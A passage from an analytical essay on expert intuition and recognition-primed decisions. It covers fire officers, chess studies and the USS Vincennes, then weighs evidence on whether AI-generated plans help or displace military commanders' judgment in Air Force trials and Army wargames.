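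Klein's side of the argument also has evidence, from nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers took them through particular cases and drew up a list of the signs the nurses had relied on. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

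Kahneman and Klein agree that an intuition of this kind is recognition in Simon's sense. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory, and that supplies the answer. The answer is worth trusting only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. People can have strong intuitions even when neither condition is met. In a fifteen-year study, experts on politics forecast long-term events no better than untrained newspaper readers, because the events were too complicated for anyone to forecast.

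Confidence doesn't help distinguish good intuitions from bad ones. It depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, and several weak reports that all repeat the same thing are very consistent. Kahneman and Klein accept that experts are good at noticing when something around them breaks a familiar pattern, as the captain did in the hot, quiet house. Experts are much worse at noticing that one of their own ideas came from a poor source.

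Kahneman and Klein still disagree about how often professionals' intuitions go wrong, partly because their fields judge expertise by different standards. Researchers in naturalistic decision making usually count someone as an expert if respected colleagues do, whereas Kahneman's colleagues compare the expert's judgments with the best that could be made from the same information. An experienced clinician can be much more accurate than a novice and still be less accurate than a formula. Klein and colleagues had no formula for fighting a fire, so the 1985 interviews can't show how the officers would have done by Kahneman's stricter standard.

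### Does combat teach good intuitions?

Kahneman and Klein describe firefighting as a fairly regular environment. They put warfare in the same class as poker, where luck matters a great deal but the best moves reliably improve the chance of success. They offer no evidence for this about warfare, and it seems truer of some parts of a commander's job than others. How long a column takes to cross a bridge, or where infantry can hide from tanks, depends on physical facts that don't change much between battles. An enemy's intentions are harder to learn to read because an enemy, unlike a fire, can deliberately give misleading signs. A commander who has learned that massed vehicles come before an attack may face an opponent who has learned it too and parks vehicles where he doesn't intend to attack.

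Predictions about where a war is heading are among the least reliable a commander makes. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasts like these close to hopeless. They also think professionals are normally skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Success in the skilled parts can make them confident in the rest. A colonel who is very good at placing a battalion may feel equally sure about whether taking a town will bring the enemy to negotiate, but has no special ability to predict that.

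Combat command looks weakest on practice. Fire officers go to hundreds of fires. Chess masters need about 10,000 hours of play, and by one estimate they learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. Very few living officers have commanded a brigade in even ten major battles, and an officer in a peacetime army may never command one in battle. Exercises partly fill the gap, but they teach the regularities that their designers put into them. If the umpires' rules undervalue drones, an officer can practise for years and acquire confident intuitions about drones that are wrong.

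Feedback is uneven too. A platoon leader who walks into an ambush learns at once that something was wrong with the route, but a general whose offensive stalls can blame the plan, the weather, the supplies, a subordinate or the enemy's luck, and may never learn which was responsible. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so spread the disease he was predicting. A naval officer who fired on every boat that looked threatening would be in a similar position, since he would rarely learn which of them had been harmless.

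These conditions support trusting a commander's intuition about nearby, physical, frequently repeated problems, but not about the enemy's plans or the course of a campaign. A formula isn't automatically better for those, because wars are short of all three things Kahneman and Klein say it needs: a reliable measure of success, a good supply of similar cases, and conditions that won't change enough to make it obsolete.

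### Is the first idea a good one?

Klein's claim that the first option experienced people consider can be a workable one is easier to test in chess than in a fire, because strong players can rate every move. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) asked players of medium and high skill to think aloud about four positions, and compared the first moves they mentioned with grandmasters' ratings. These moves were far better than a random draw from the legal ones. That fits the model, but random legal moves are a weak comparison, because a position in the middle of a game often has thirty or more of them and many lose a piece.

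Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, set a higher standard by comparing people's first ideas with their own later ones. They showed 85 young handball players short video scenes of attacks, each ending in a frozen picture. The players imagined that they had the ball and immediately said what they would do. They then had 45 seconds to study the picture and name other options before choosing the best. Experienced coaches rated all the answers. Players stuck with their first idea about 60% of the time. The first ideas were on average better than both the later ones and the final choices, so players who changed their minds tended to choose a worse option.

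Johnson and Raab explained this with a rule they called "take the first". Memory produces options roughly in order of how well they suit the situation, so a person with experience does best to stop early and pick the first. This goes further than Klein's model, in which a commander with time imagines carrying out the first option and may reject it. The handball players could only look harder at a still picture to imagine whether a pass would fail.

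Later studies of athletes give mixed support. In *When to blink and when to think*, 54 handball players chose among attacking moves, and those who preferred to rely on intuition chose faster and better. But the more expert players were also more intuitive, so the better choices could have come from skill. *Does Playing Experience Improve Coaching?* compared high-skilled and low-skilled soccer players and coaches and found no significant difference in the quality of their first choices. The test had only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of the size observed, so the result is little evidence either way.

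Two recent chess studies are more informative because they measure skill by ratings that players earn in games. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) tested 34 players, most of them at a European university championship. Ten were masters, including six grandmasters, fourteen were other strong tournament players, and ten had ratings below 2,000, which is still well above a casual player. Each player had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to calculate and choose a final move. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program stronger than any human, agreed on a score for each move from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move).

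The masters' first candidate move was significantly better than their second and third. In the two weaker groups, the order in which moves came to mind had no clear relation to their quality. The masters' quick moves were also about as good as the ones they chose after four more minutes, while the other players' moves improved with time. Medvegy and colleagues conclude that masters can trust their intuition, but the statistical support is a little weaker than that suggests. Their test of whether extra time helped the groups differently fell short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07), and a sample of ten masters and four positions is too small to rule out a modest benefit from thinking longer.

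In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment online with 92 mostly weaker players, using the same positions and time limits. This time the first move was not significantly better than the second, third or fourth, and players kept it as their final choice in only 37% of cases. The players also seem to have gained from thinking. The experts' average score was 2.32 under time pressure and 2.93 without it, and in the tactical positions, where a single mistake can lose the game, it rose from 2.22 to 3.11. Raab and colleagues nevertheless state in their abstract that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with those averages.

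Neither study supports the idea that experts do well because they think of fewer options. Medvegy and colleagues predicted that masters would name fewer moves. The masters named slightly more, but the difference wasn't significant. In the 2026 study, higher-rated players generally named more moves.

The first option can therefore be very good, but the best evidence for this comes from top chess players, who have practiced for thousands of hours at a game with fixed rules and an immediate result. Among slightly weaker players, the advantage of the first idea fades and extra thinking time starts to help. No study has rated commanders on the same scale as chess players. Most commanders see little combat, so assuming that they resemble grandmasters would be optimistic.

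### Questioning what you recognise

If recognition is usually useful and sometimes wrong, commanders need a way to check it without going back to the scoring table. Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Steve Wolf proposed one, the recognition/metacognition model, in *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (1996). Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. In their account, experts first recognise the situation, as Klein describes, and then examine their reasons for that judgment.

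Suppose a fast boat leaves a hostile port and turns towards a warship. The officer on watch recognises an attack. Before acting, he makes what Cohen and colleagues call a quick test, asking whether there is time to think, whether a mistake would be serious, and whether the situation is unusual. If there is no time, or if the case is routine and little is at stake, he acts on what he has recognised. Otherwise he waits and looks for faults in his assessment.

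He can look for gaps, for example that he doesn't know if the boat is armed. He can look for conflicts, such as the boat being alone, in daylight, though this enemy usually attacks in groups. He can also look for assumptions in his reading, such as that the boat's crew has seen the warship and is steering towards it on purpose.

He then tries to repair the faults. He can gather information, perhaps by changing course to see if the boat follows. He can search his memory for other reasons boats turn at that spot. Or he can explain a conflict away by supposing, for instance, that the lone boat is a decoy. This lets him keep his original reading but adds an assumption. Cohen and colleagues expect a good officer to keep track of these assumptions and try a different reading when the current one needs too many. He repeats the quick test as he works, and stops when further thought is no longer worthwhile.

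He has one reading of the situation, which he improves or replaces, and he never lists courses of action and scores them. The model therefore refines Klein's rather than rejecting it. One could argue that Klein's model already covers this checking, since expectancies warn a commander who has misread the situation. But an expectancy helps only after something surprising has happened, and the checking in this model can start before then. Nothing surprised the lieutenant on the overpass until the woman began to slip through the ladder belt, and by then it was too late to question his assumptions.

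Cohen and colleagues drew on interviews with naval officers about past incidents, so their model has the same weakness as the fireground study. It describes what some experienced officers report doing, but doesn't show that officers who do it make better decisions.

Klein has his own method for exposing hidden assumptions, called a premortem. A team describes its plan, then imagines that the plan has been a disaster. Everyone takes two minutes to write down why it failed, and they read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. People can think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and subordinates don't look disloyal for criticizing the plan because they have been told to explain why it failed. Kahneman also recommends the method. It suits a staff planning tomorrow's operation much better than an officer with a few minutes to decide whether to fire.

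### The USS Vincennes

Captain Will Rogers had about that long on 3 July 1988. His ship, the American cruiser USS Vincennes, was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that both airliners and military jets used. It flew towards the ship and didn't answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers's crew identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and told him that it was descending and picking up speed, as if to attack. About seven minutes after take-off he fired two missiles. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, on a scheduled trip to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

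The Vincennes had some of the most advanced equipment in the Navy, and its recordings contradicted the crew. They showed that the aircraft had been climbing the whole time, inside a civilian air corridor, and sending a civilian identification signal. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, traced the mistake to an early report of a military signal, which may have come from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and the ship was already in a fight. The investigators concluded that once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, crew members under stress unconsciously distorted later information to fit. They called this "scenario fulfillment". They also found that Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him.

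On this account, the shootdown is a clear case of mistaken recognition that then shaped what people noticed. It also shows why confidence is a poor guide. The intelligence warning, the gunboats, the airport, the radio silence and the reported signal all suggested a hostile aircraft. But the aircraft was an airliner running late, and most of those signs would have been the same in either case.

Klein disputed the diagnosis in his book *Sources of Power* (1998), doubting that bias was needed to explain the report of a descent. The ship's computer system had changed the number it used to track the airliner, and the old number now belonged to a distant American military aircraft that was descending. If Rogers asked about the old number, he may have received an accurate report about the military aircraft instead of the airliner. The displays made this mistake harder to catch because they gave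 altitude as a figure without showing whether it was rising or falling.

Others dispute the circumstances of the attack as well as the psychological explanation for it. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was not a threat, and he later criticised the Vincennes as too aggressive. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, who had been the most senior American officer when the attack happened, acknowledged that the cruiser had been inside Iranian waters, which the Navy's public account had left out. Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate. The United States denied this, and in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families without admitting liability.

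The shootdown led the Navy to fund research on decisions under stress, and Kahneman and Klein credit it with drawing the field of naturalistic decision making together. It is unclear how much a method like Cohen's would have helped Rogers. The stakes were extremely high and the situation was unusual, so a quick test would have favored thinking for as long as he safely could. Asking what he was assuming might have led him to question whether the aircraft was descending. But if Klein is right about the tracking numbers, Rogers couldn't have found the error by examining his own reasoning, because someone had to go back to the screen, find the right aircraft and read its altitude twice.

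## Two views of a machine's first option

People disagree about whether it helps commanders to see a machine's plan first. On the replacement view, the plan takes the place of the idea that the commander's own experience would have produced. On the supporting view, the plan gives the commander something useful to judge using that experience. Both views are compatible with the research on fire officers, because those officers almost never had to choose from options that someone else had supplied.

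### A river crossing, with and without a plan on the screen

An invented example shows how the replacement argument works. A battalion commander must get her troops across a river before dawn. Scouts report that the only bridge is intact and has a dozen guards, that the water is low at a ford two kilometres upstream, and that enemy engineers spent the previous afternoon at the bridge.

Suppose the screen is blank. The commander has seen defenders leave a bridge standing so that attackers would bunch up on it, and this looks like the same trick. The engineers, who may have laid explosives, now matter more to her than the guards. She expects the guards to give way easily if she threatens the bridge. She also knows to make a noisy show of attacking the bridge while most of the battalion crosses at the ford. When she imagines the crossing, she sees the trucks sinking into the mud on the far bank,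 so she sends for metal matting. If the guards fight hard for the bridge, she will know she may have misread the situation.

Now suppose the screen already shows a plan to rush the bridge when she sits down. The bridge is the fastest route, a dozen guards can't hold off a battalion, and the software estimates light losses. She checks the plan as she would check one of her own, by imagining it carried out. The lead company can get there in time, there is enough smoke to cover it, and the road beyond can take the trucks. She finds nothing wrong and gives the order. When the guards run, she thinks the plan is working, though she would have suspected a trap if she had started with a blank screen.

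The argument is that recognition gives a commander cues, goals, expectancies and an action together, whereas the plan on the screen gives her only an action. Software can add estimates of time and losses, but she can't learn from them what she would see if the plan were based on a misreading of the situation. She has to work out her own understanding of the situation separately, and she may never do so.

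Serial evaluation gives the first option a large advantage, which a scoring table would not. Suppose the commander's idea and the machine's each have an 80% chance of passing her check. If she starts with her own, she adopts it 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases she checks the machine's plan and accepts it 80% of the time, which is 16% of all cases. If she starts with the machine's plan, the figures swap, and she adopts it 80% of the time even though it is no better.

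Her check is also less thorough than it seems. She mentally simulates an action in the situation as she understands it, so she can find mud on the far bank but not a trap she hasn't thought of. The captain in the hot, quiet house got his men out because the fire didn't behave as he himself had expected. If he had only been following an instruction to spray the back room, he might have had less reason to worry.

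There are reasons to doubt this argument. Recognition is fast, so an experienced commander may suspect the trap while she is still reading the plan. It is also unclear whether people stop at the first acceptable option when someone else proposes it. At the car crash in the 1985 study, the acting lieutenant didn't use the hydraulic tool that the others were shouting for. In another incident that Klein and colleagues recorded, a higher-ranking officer took over a fire and gave the previous commander an order that the commander thought was wrong. The commander deliberated about whether to obey, rather than only checking whether the order would work. But both men had been able to look at the scene for themselves, whereas the commander at the river saw the plan before she had thought about the bridge.

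### From the 1985 prediction to the triage trap

At the end of their report on the fire officers, Klein and colleagues warned against designing decision aids only around the textbook method of comparing options. They predicted that aids offering options would go unused or worsen performance under time pressure, while aids to situation awareness would improve it. They called this a hypothesis and thought it might depend on the user's experience and style of thinking.

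Their reason was different from the replacement argument. They thought that people short of time could not make the comparisons such an aid would require. That was a sensible worry about a system that gives its user a table to fill in. Software can now score the plans itself and put one at the top, so the commander at the river doesn't have to compare them. Anyone who defends the prediction today has to rely on the other reason, that she will accept the plan too easily.

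The prediction that aids would go unused looks doubtful after recent trials. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), said that one tasking used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could complete five or six in that time. However, people at a trial are there to use the tool. The popularity of the Maven Smart System is also weak evidence against the prediction, because it mostly helps commanders see what is happening, and Klein and colleagues expected that kind of aid to succeed.

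*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) is about options that never reach the commander. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, distinguishes this problem from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately checking it against other evidence. A commander with automation bias can see several possible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system has already filtered out the other targets, and the commander can only approve or reject the one left.

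Talbert saw something similar in a training exercise where he played on the enemy side. His team had an AI system searching a hotel's surveillance cameras for a member of the other team, who slipped out of a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system gave that camera a low priority and ranked more confident matches from elsewhere higher. An analyst who had been looking at the higher-ranked pictures went back to the footage only after another sensor suggested that the person had left, and then recognised them by a slight unevenness in their walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration rather than proof.

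His remedies wouldn't fully satisfy someone who holds the replacement view. He wants military doctrine to require that systems show competing hypotheses, alternative targets and uncertainty, even if this takes longer. A longer list helps a commander who lacks alternatives, but not one who stops at the first acceptable plan on it. He would also hide the machine's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, but the analyst would still see the recommendation itself, which is what the replacement argument is about. Another proposal does more to address that argument because it requires at least some understanding of the situation. Before authorising a strike, the decision maker would have to say in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment.

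A person can agree that machines shape choices without wanting the machine to present its option second. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026), Elise Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, describes how AI structures choice by filtering information and ordering options. She regards this as a source of military power because a force that acts quickly enough can leave its opponent with few responses. For the force's own commanders, she recommends moving human authority closer to or further from the machine as the pace of events and the risk of escalation change. In one of her arrangements, people continuously influence how the machine frames the problem. Under that arrangement, the commander at the river would have had a say before the bridge plan appeared.

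The incident closest to the river example happened at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame in which one team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier games. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

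Wilcox and Metcalf think the first plan anchored the team, much as a high price anchors a guess about German cars. They advise planners to think about a problem before taking it to an AI. They call their evidence anecdotal, and it comes from one team, with no other team for comparison. The players did find the flaw, and a bad plan from a confident colonel might have lasted just as long. The machine's plan counts as replacement only if it displaced a better one that the team would otherwise have thought of, and nobody knows what the team would have planned without it.

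### The case for letting the machine go first

Supporters of these systems point out that a staff can examine only a small part of a large problem. Suppose an air operation has five possible routes, four ways to arrange refuelling and three ways to deal with air defences. That makes 60 combinations, ignoring timing, and a hurried staff may work out only three. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, expects conversational AI to widen the search in training. A section leader could try several manoeuvres in a few minutes and see how each would affect supplies or operations in space and cyberspace.

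The highway rescue shows why a wider search can matter. A program that listed every piece of equipment on the truck might have reminded the lieutenant of the rope.

Software can miss things too. In a crisis exercise on 1 July 2025, student Army strategists wrote proposals for the American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the students never mentioned Taiwan and that the AI never prompted them to, apparently because neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. They conclude that such systems can't reason about situations without precedent. An omission that the students also made is weak evidence for that, and newer models may do better. But an AI that works from the same documents as the staff can easily miss the same things.

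Another argument for the machine is that some commanders lack relevant experience. The chiefs at the pumping station had no prototype for a burning oil tank, so an outside plan would not have replaced their own recognition of what to do. Many officers would be in the same position at the start of a major war. A machine's first option might help them as the two specialists from the south would have helped the chiefs if they had arrived on the first night.

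Those specialists had seen similar fires before, but the machine's training data may not include a similar war. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in a 2025 report that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and that data about combat is scarce. CSET sees promise in decision aids for commanders who must combine a lot of information quickly. It recommends that commanders decide in advance when their forces may use an aid, train and test the operators, and keep records of failures.

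CSET also separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate how long a column will take to cross a bridge far better than it can predict how the enemy will respond. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting human intuition divide problems in much the same way. The machine is therefore most reliable on the physical problems where an experienced commander's intuition is also fairly good, and least helpful on the enemy's intentions, where the commander most needs help. It can still save time on the physical problems and do the arithmetic more accurately.

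Supporters also argue that a ranked list is one more piece of evidence, like a weather forecast, and that the commander still relies on intuition to decide what to do with it. In another version of the river example, the commander suspects a trap only because an exercise years ago made a strong impression on her, and the engineers had in fact been repairing the bridge. She sees the plan to rush the bridge, wonders why the software rates it so highly, and sends scouts to look for explosives. They find none, and she gets across hours earlier than she would have by the ford.

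The machine's plan improved her judgment here because it contradicted an idea she already had. Without an idea of her own, she would have nothing to compare the plan with. The plan may also be weaker evidence than it appears, because if she and the software both worked from the same scouts' report, their agreement is little evidence that the report was right.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force team behind many of the recent trials, compares the software to a staff officer. He told DefenseScoop that staff officers already "package the options for the general", and that he wants computers to do this work and give commanders a better "menu of decisions". His comparison is a strong objection to the replacement view, because commanders have received options from their staffs for generations and few people think this has destroyed their judgment.

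But a commander normally gives a human staff some guidance before it starts, and then has hours to think while it works. The commander can also ask the officer who wrote the plan what worried them about it. A plan that appears in eight seconds removes those hours, which may have helped the commander's judgment more than anyone realised. If so, the speed and timing of the machine's plan matter more than the fact that the commander didn't come up with it.

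Mosaic warfare, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began promoting in 2017, divides the work between commander and machine more deliberately. Commanders would fight with many small units, combined in different ways like tiles, instead of a few large and expensive ones. Because no staff could work out the combinations quickly enough, advocates proposed human command with machine control. The commander sets the task and the restrictions, the software works out which units could carry it out and how, and the commander approves a plan.

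Ohlund describes a similar arrangement in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. A human "in the loop" helps create the decision. With a human "on the loop", the computer makes recommendations, sets priorities and puts them in sequence, and the human makes some final decisions.

An advantage of human command with machine control is that the commander must think about the situation before the software starts. But it separates the goal from the action, whereas a commander who recognizes a situation sees both together. The captain at the laundry-chute fire changed his goal because, while fighting the fire, he saw how far it had spread. A commander who sets a task and leaves the method to a machine may learn too late that the task was wrong.

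Delaporte is optimistic about these tools but warns of dependence on them, particularly among less experienced users. This complicates the argument from inexperience, because the officers who could gain most from a machine's option are also the least able to recognize a bad one.

### Machine plans against staff plans

The best-known trials are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming. Software companies and a military team quickly build planning tools and test them in Las Vegas with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force held three sprints in 2025. The first began with a baseline phase in which battle managers had only their existing tools and training, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force said AI made the battle managers' work seven times faster without adding mistakes.

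The second and third sprints tested tasks closer to planning a battle.

| | Second sprint | Third sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan courses of action across several domains |
| Staff time | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Machine time | About 8 seconds for ten plans | Under a minute |
| Workable staff plans | No figure given | 48% |
| Workable machine plans | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

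In the second sprint, the machines produced plans about 400 times as fast as the staff. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the 70% in the table to more than 90%. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), saying that the errors in the machine plans were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if the staff made mistakes too. But a commander looking for the first acceptable plan would be likely to miss a subtle error.

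The volume of output creates another problem. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, each company would have produced more than 1,800 bad solutions. No commander can read 300 plans for one problem during a battle, so software will have to choose which few appear and in what order, and that ranking matters more as the number of options grows.

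In the third sprint, in the autumn of 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had an hour to solve problems such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. Just under half of the staff plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% of those from the best machine. Henley reports that the team saw no AI hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Lieutenant Nguyen told her that some of the machine plans were "about 80% solutions".

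Ohlund himself listed reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. People had about 20 pages to read beforehand and often forgot the details under pressure. The data was an unclassified approximation of what they normally used. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so that its software could use them.

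The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the human planners as a whole. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and in its published accounts it doesn't describe the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from machines. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

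These conditions make the sprint more like the pumping station than an ordinary house fire. The operators faced unfamiliar problems with unfamiliar data, so they had little to recognise. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared machine can help people in that position, which may be common in a real war. It doesn't show that a machine would outperform an experienced air commander on a familiar problem.

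In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools. One identified and categorised what was in the battlespace, another matched it with available forces, and a third generated courses of action. This weakens the claim that a machine supplies only an action, since the first tool also supplies a reading of the situation. But a commander who adopts the software's reading may not have the expectancies she would need to notice that it was wrong. Ohlund said the early results showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way.

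Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, describes a more recent sprint that compared baseline runs with runs using the companies' tools. Researchers observed both the process and the demands on the operators, but Henley does not report what share of the plans were workable. Ohlund wants future trials to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be closer to real command, and plans would be much harder to score as valid or invalid.

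In two wargames at the US Army Command and General Staff College, officers wrote the plans themselves, and AI worked out how those plans would fare against the enemy. In Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, instructors and students describe a game on 12 November 2025. Two groups of 16 officers had spent three days planning a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. With AI they completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without it managed one or two. The article claims a fivefold gain, but nine appears to be the total for both groups, so each group's gain may have been smaller.

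Senior observers thought the resulting plans were comparable to those of an experienced headquarters. In the sixth turn, the AI identified a coming fuel shortage at a staging base, which the supply officers had missed. The officers corrected the AI when it underestimated the enemy's missile attacks. Supporters hope that officers and AI will catch some of each other's mistakes in this way. But the people who ran the game wrote the account, and they want AI in every planning exercise at the college.

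Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes another game at the college, in which a battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The AI calculated that the battalion would keep 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%. The officers' "gut check" was that this was too optimistic. When they asked the AI for its reasoning, it cited the air support and artillery available to the battalion. The officers realised they had assumed these would have little effect.

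They ran the turn again with weaker support. The battalion's remaining strength fell to 65% with weak artillery, 70% with weak air support and 55% with both. This shows that the AI's answer depended on the support, as its output had stated. The article treats the result as proof that the AI's logic was sound, but it doesn't show that 75% was realistic, because the same software produced all four figures. In the same wargame, detailed instructions had consistently made the AI too favourable to friendly forces. Still, the officers discovered an assumption they hadn't known they were making.

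In both games the officers had a plan before the software gave its result, and in the second they also had a strong expectation of how the fight should go. The games therefore support a commander-first arrangement, in which people form their own idea before they see the machine's. The War College team that went wrong had used Donovan machine-first, asking it for a solution before forming their own. Three games with different tasks can't show whether that order caused the team's mistake.

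### The choice nobody recorded

None of these trials recorded what a particular commander would have chosen without the machine. The sprints included crews working unaided, but the published results compare the speed, number and validity of plans. They don't show whether someone who accepted a machine's plan would otherwise have come up with a better one, a worse one or the same one. Asking commanders afterwards wouldn't help much, because a commander, like the shoppers with the stockings, might be sure that the order had made no difference to her.

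The share of workable plans is also a poor guide to the quality of decisions, which depends on which plan the commander adopts and whether she notices when it starts to fail. If a staff writes three plans, each with a 48% chance of being workable, and their errors are independent, at least one will be workable about 86% of the time. A good commander might pick it out. On the same assumption, a machine whose plans are 97% workable will include at least one unworkable plan in about a quarter of its lists of ten.

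### Where the views part

Military commanders may not rely on recognition. The fireground studies are about people who see many fires and decide in minutes, often alone. If a commander with a staff and an afternoon compares several plans, the machine's plan is one more to compare, and there is much less for it to replace. The replacement view is most worrying for commanders who work like the fire officers, particularly if their own first ideas are good.

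The two views differ on whether the order of presentation matters. If the commander treats the machine's plan as evidence, she would reach much the same decision whether she saw it before or after forming her own. If the machine's plan replaces her own thinking, she would adopt it more often when she saw it first, including when it was wrong. Seeing it first would improve her decisions if the machine's plans were better than hers, but an effect of order would also give whoever designs the display some control over the outcome.

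Even if a machine's first option does displace the commander's, the machine doesn't have to start by offering one. It could show her what has changed at the bridge, check her plan for faults once she has one, or suggest an alternative only when her plan fails. In 1985, Klein and colleagues expected that aids to situation awareness would help where aids that supplied options would not. If they were right, a commander could have much of the machine's speed and memory and still be the first to recognize what kind of situation she is in.

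## Do military commanders choose as fire officers do?

After its work on fire officers, Klein's firm studied soldiers and sailors, as did other researchers later. Their subjects were lieutenants in tanks, officers in the control rooms of warships, and staffs and generals in headquarters. Most of the experienced ones seldom compared courses of action side by side. But the researchers counted different things in different studies, and there is less evidence about higher ranks.

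### Lieutenants in tanks

Brezovic, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Decision Making in Armored Platoon Command*, followed 21 new second lieutenants at Fort Knox, where the US Army trained its tank officers. The lieutenants took turns leading a platoon, mostly in mock combat against other trainees. A researcher rode in the platoon leader's tank and interviewed him afterwards, usually within an hour. Another researcher interviewed the instructor, a sergeant who had ridden on the back of the tank and then listed the hardest decisions.

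This was a better method than the one in the fire study because the researcher had seen the events, and the lieutenant had to remember options from only an hour earlier, while some fire officers had to remember them from years earlier.

The researchers could classify 55 decisions. In 23 (42%), the lieutenant recognised the situation and acted. In 18 (33%), he compared two or more actions, and in 14 (about 25%), he compared two or more explanations of what was happening. Brezovic and colleagues compared the 42% with the 80% recognition rate they had found among fire officers, and concluded that people deliberate when they lack the experience to recognise a situation.

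They may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the instructors had picked out the most difficult decisions, while the 80% figure includes trivial ones. The lieutenants' 42% is close to the 46% that Klein's team later found for novice fire officers on non-routine decisions, as one would expect of people in their first week of leading tanks in the field.

The study also has no figure for experienced tank commanders. The instructors weren't in command, so the researchers thought it would be speculation to say how they would have chosen, and didn't code it. Brezovic and colleagues say that the instructors had no trouble recognising what was going on, but the instructors knew the ground well and didn't have to give orders.

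The instructors differed from the students mostly in foresight. Both groups mentioned much the same features of each situation. The correlation between how often each group mentioned each kind of feature was 0.75 on the first day and above 0.9 after that. But the instructors talked about what the enemy might do 107 times, and the students 67 times. A student would work out where his platoon should go, and an instructor would also work out how the enemy would respond. In terms of the recognition model, the students had the cues but lacked the expectancies.

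The fire officers had rarely used analogues, which are memories of single past events, but the lieutenants used 26 in four days. Thirteen helped, seven did harm and six had mixed effects. One lieutenant chose a route because he had driven it without difficulty about two weeks earlier, and didn't consider how the weather might have changed the ground since. "So I basically screwed up," he said. Another aimed his whole platoon at the approach an attacker had used before. It worked, but his instructor thought a cleverer enemy would have come round both sides and destroyed him.

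So a little experience can be a poor guide. An officer with one memory of a piece of ground feels that he recognises it, as an officer with a hundred memories does, and he may act just as quickly.

Deliberating didn't serve the lieutenants well either, as many were "killed" while they stopped to think. The Army's training plan for tank platoons expected a leader who met the enemy to work out its strength, make-up and position and report them immediately. Brezovic and colleagues point out that even doing this hastily would hold up the platoon for several seconds under fire. The instructors scored each decision out of seven, which could have shown whether the recognised decisions were better than the deliberated ones, but the study doesn't break the scores down by type of decision.

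### Officers on warships

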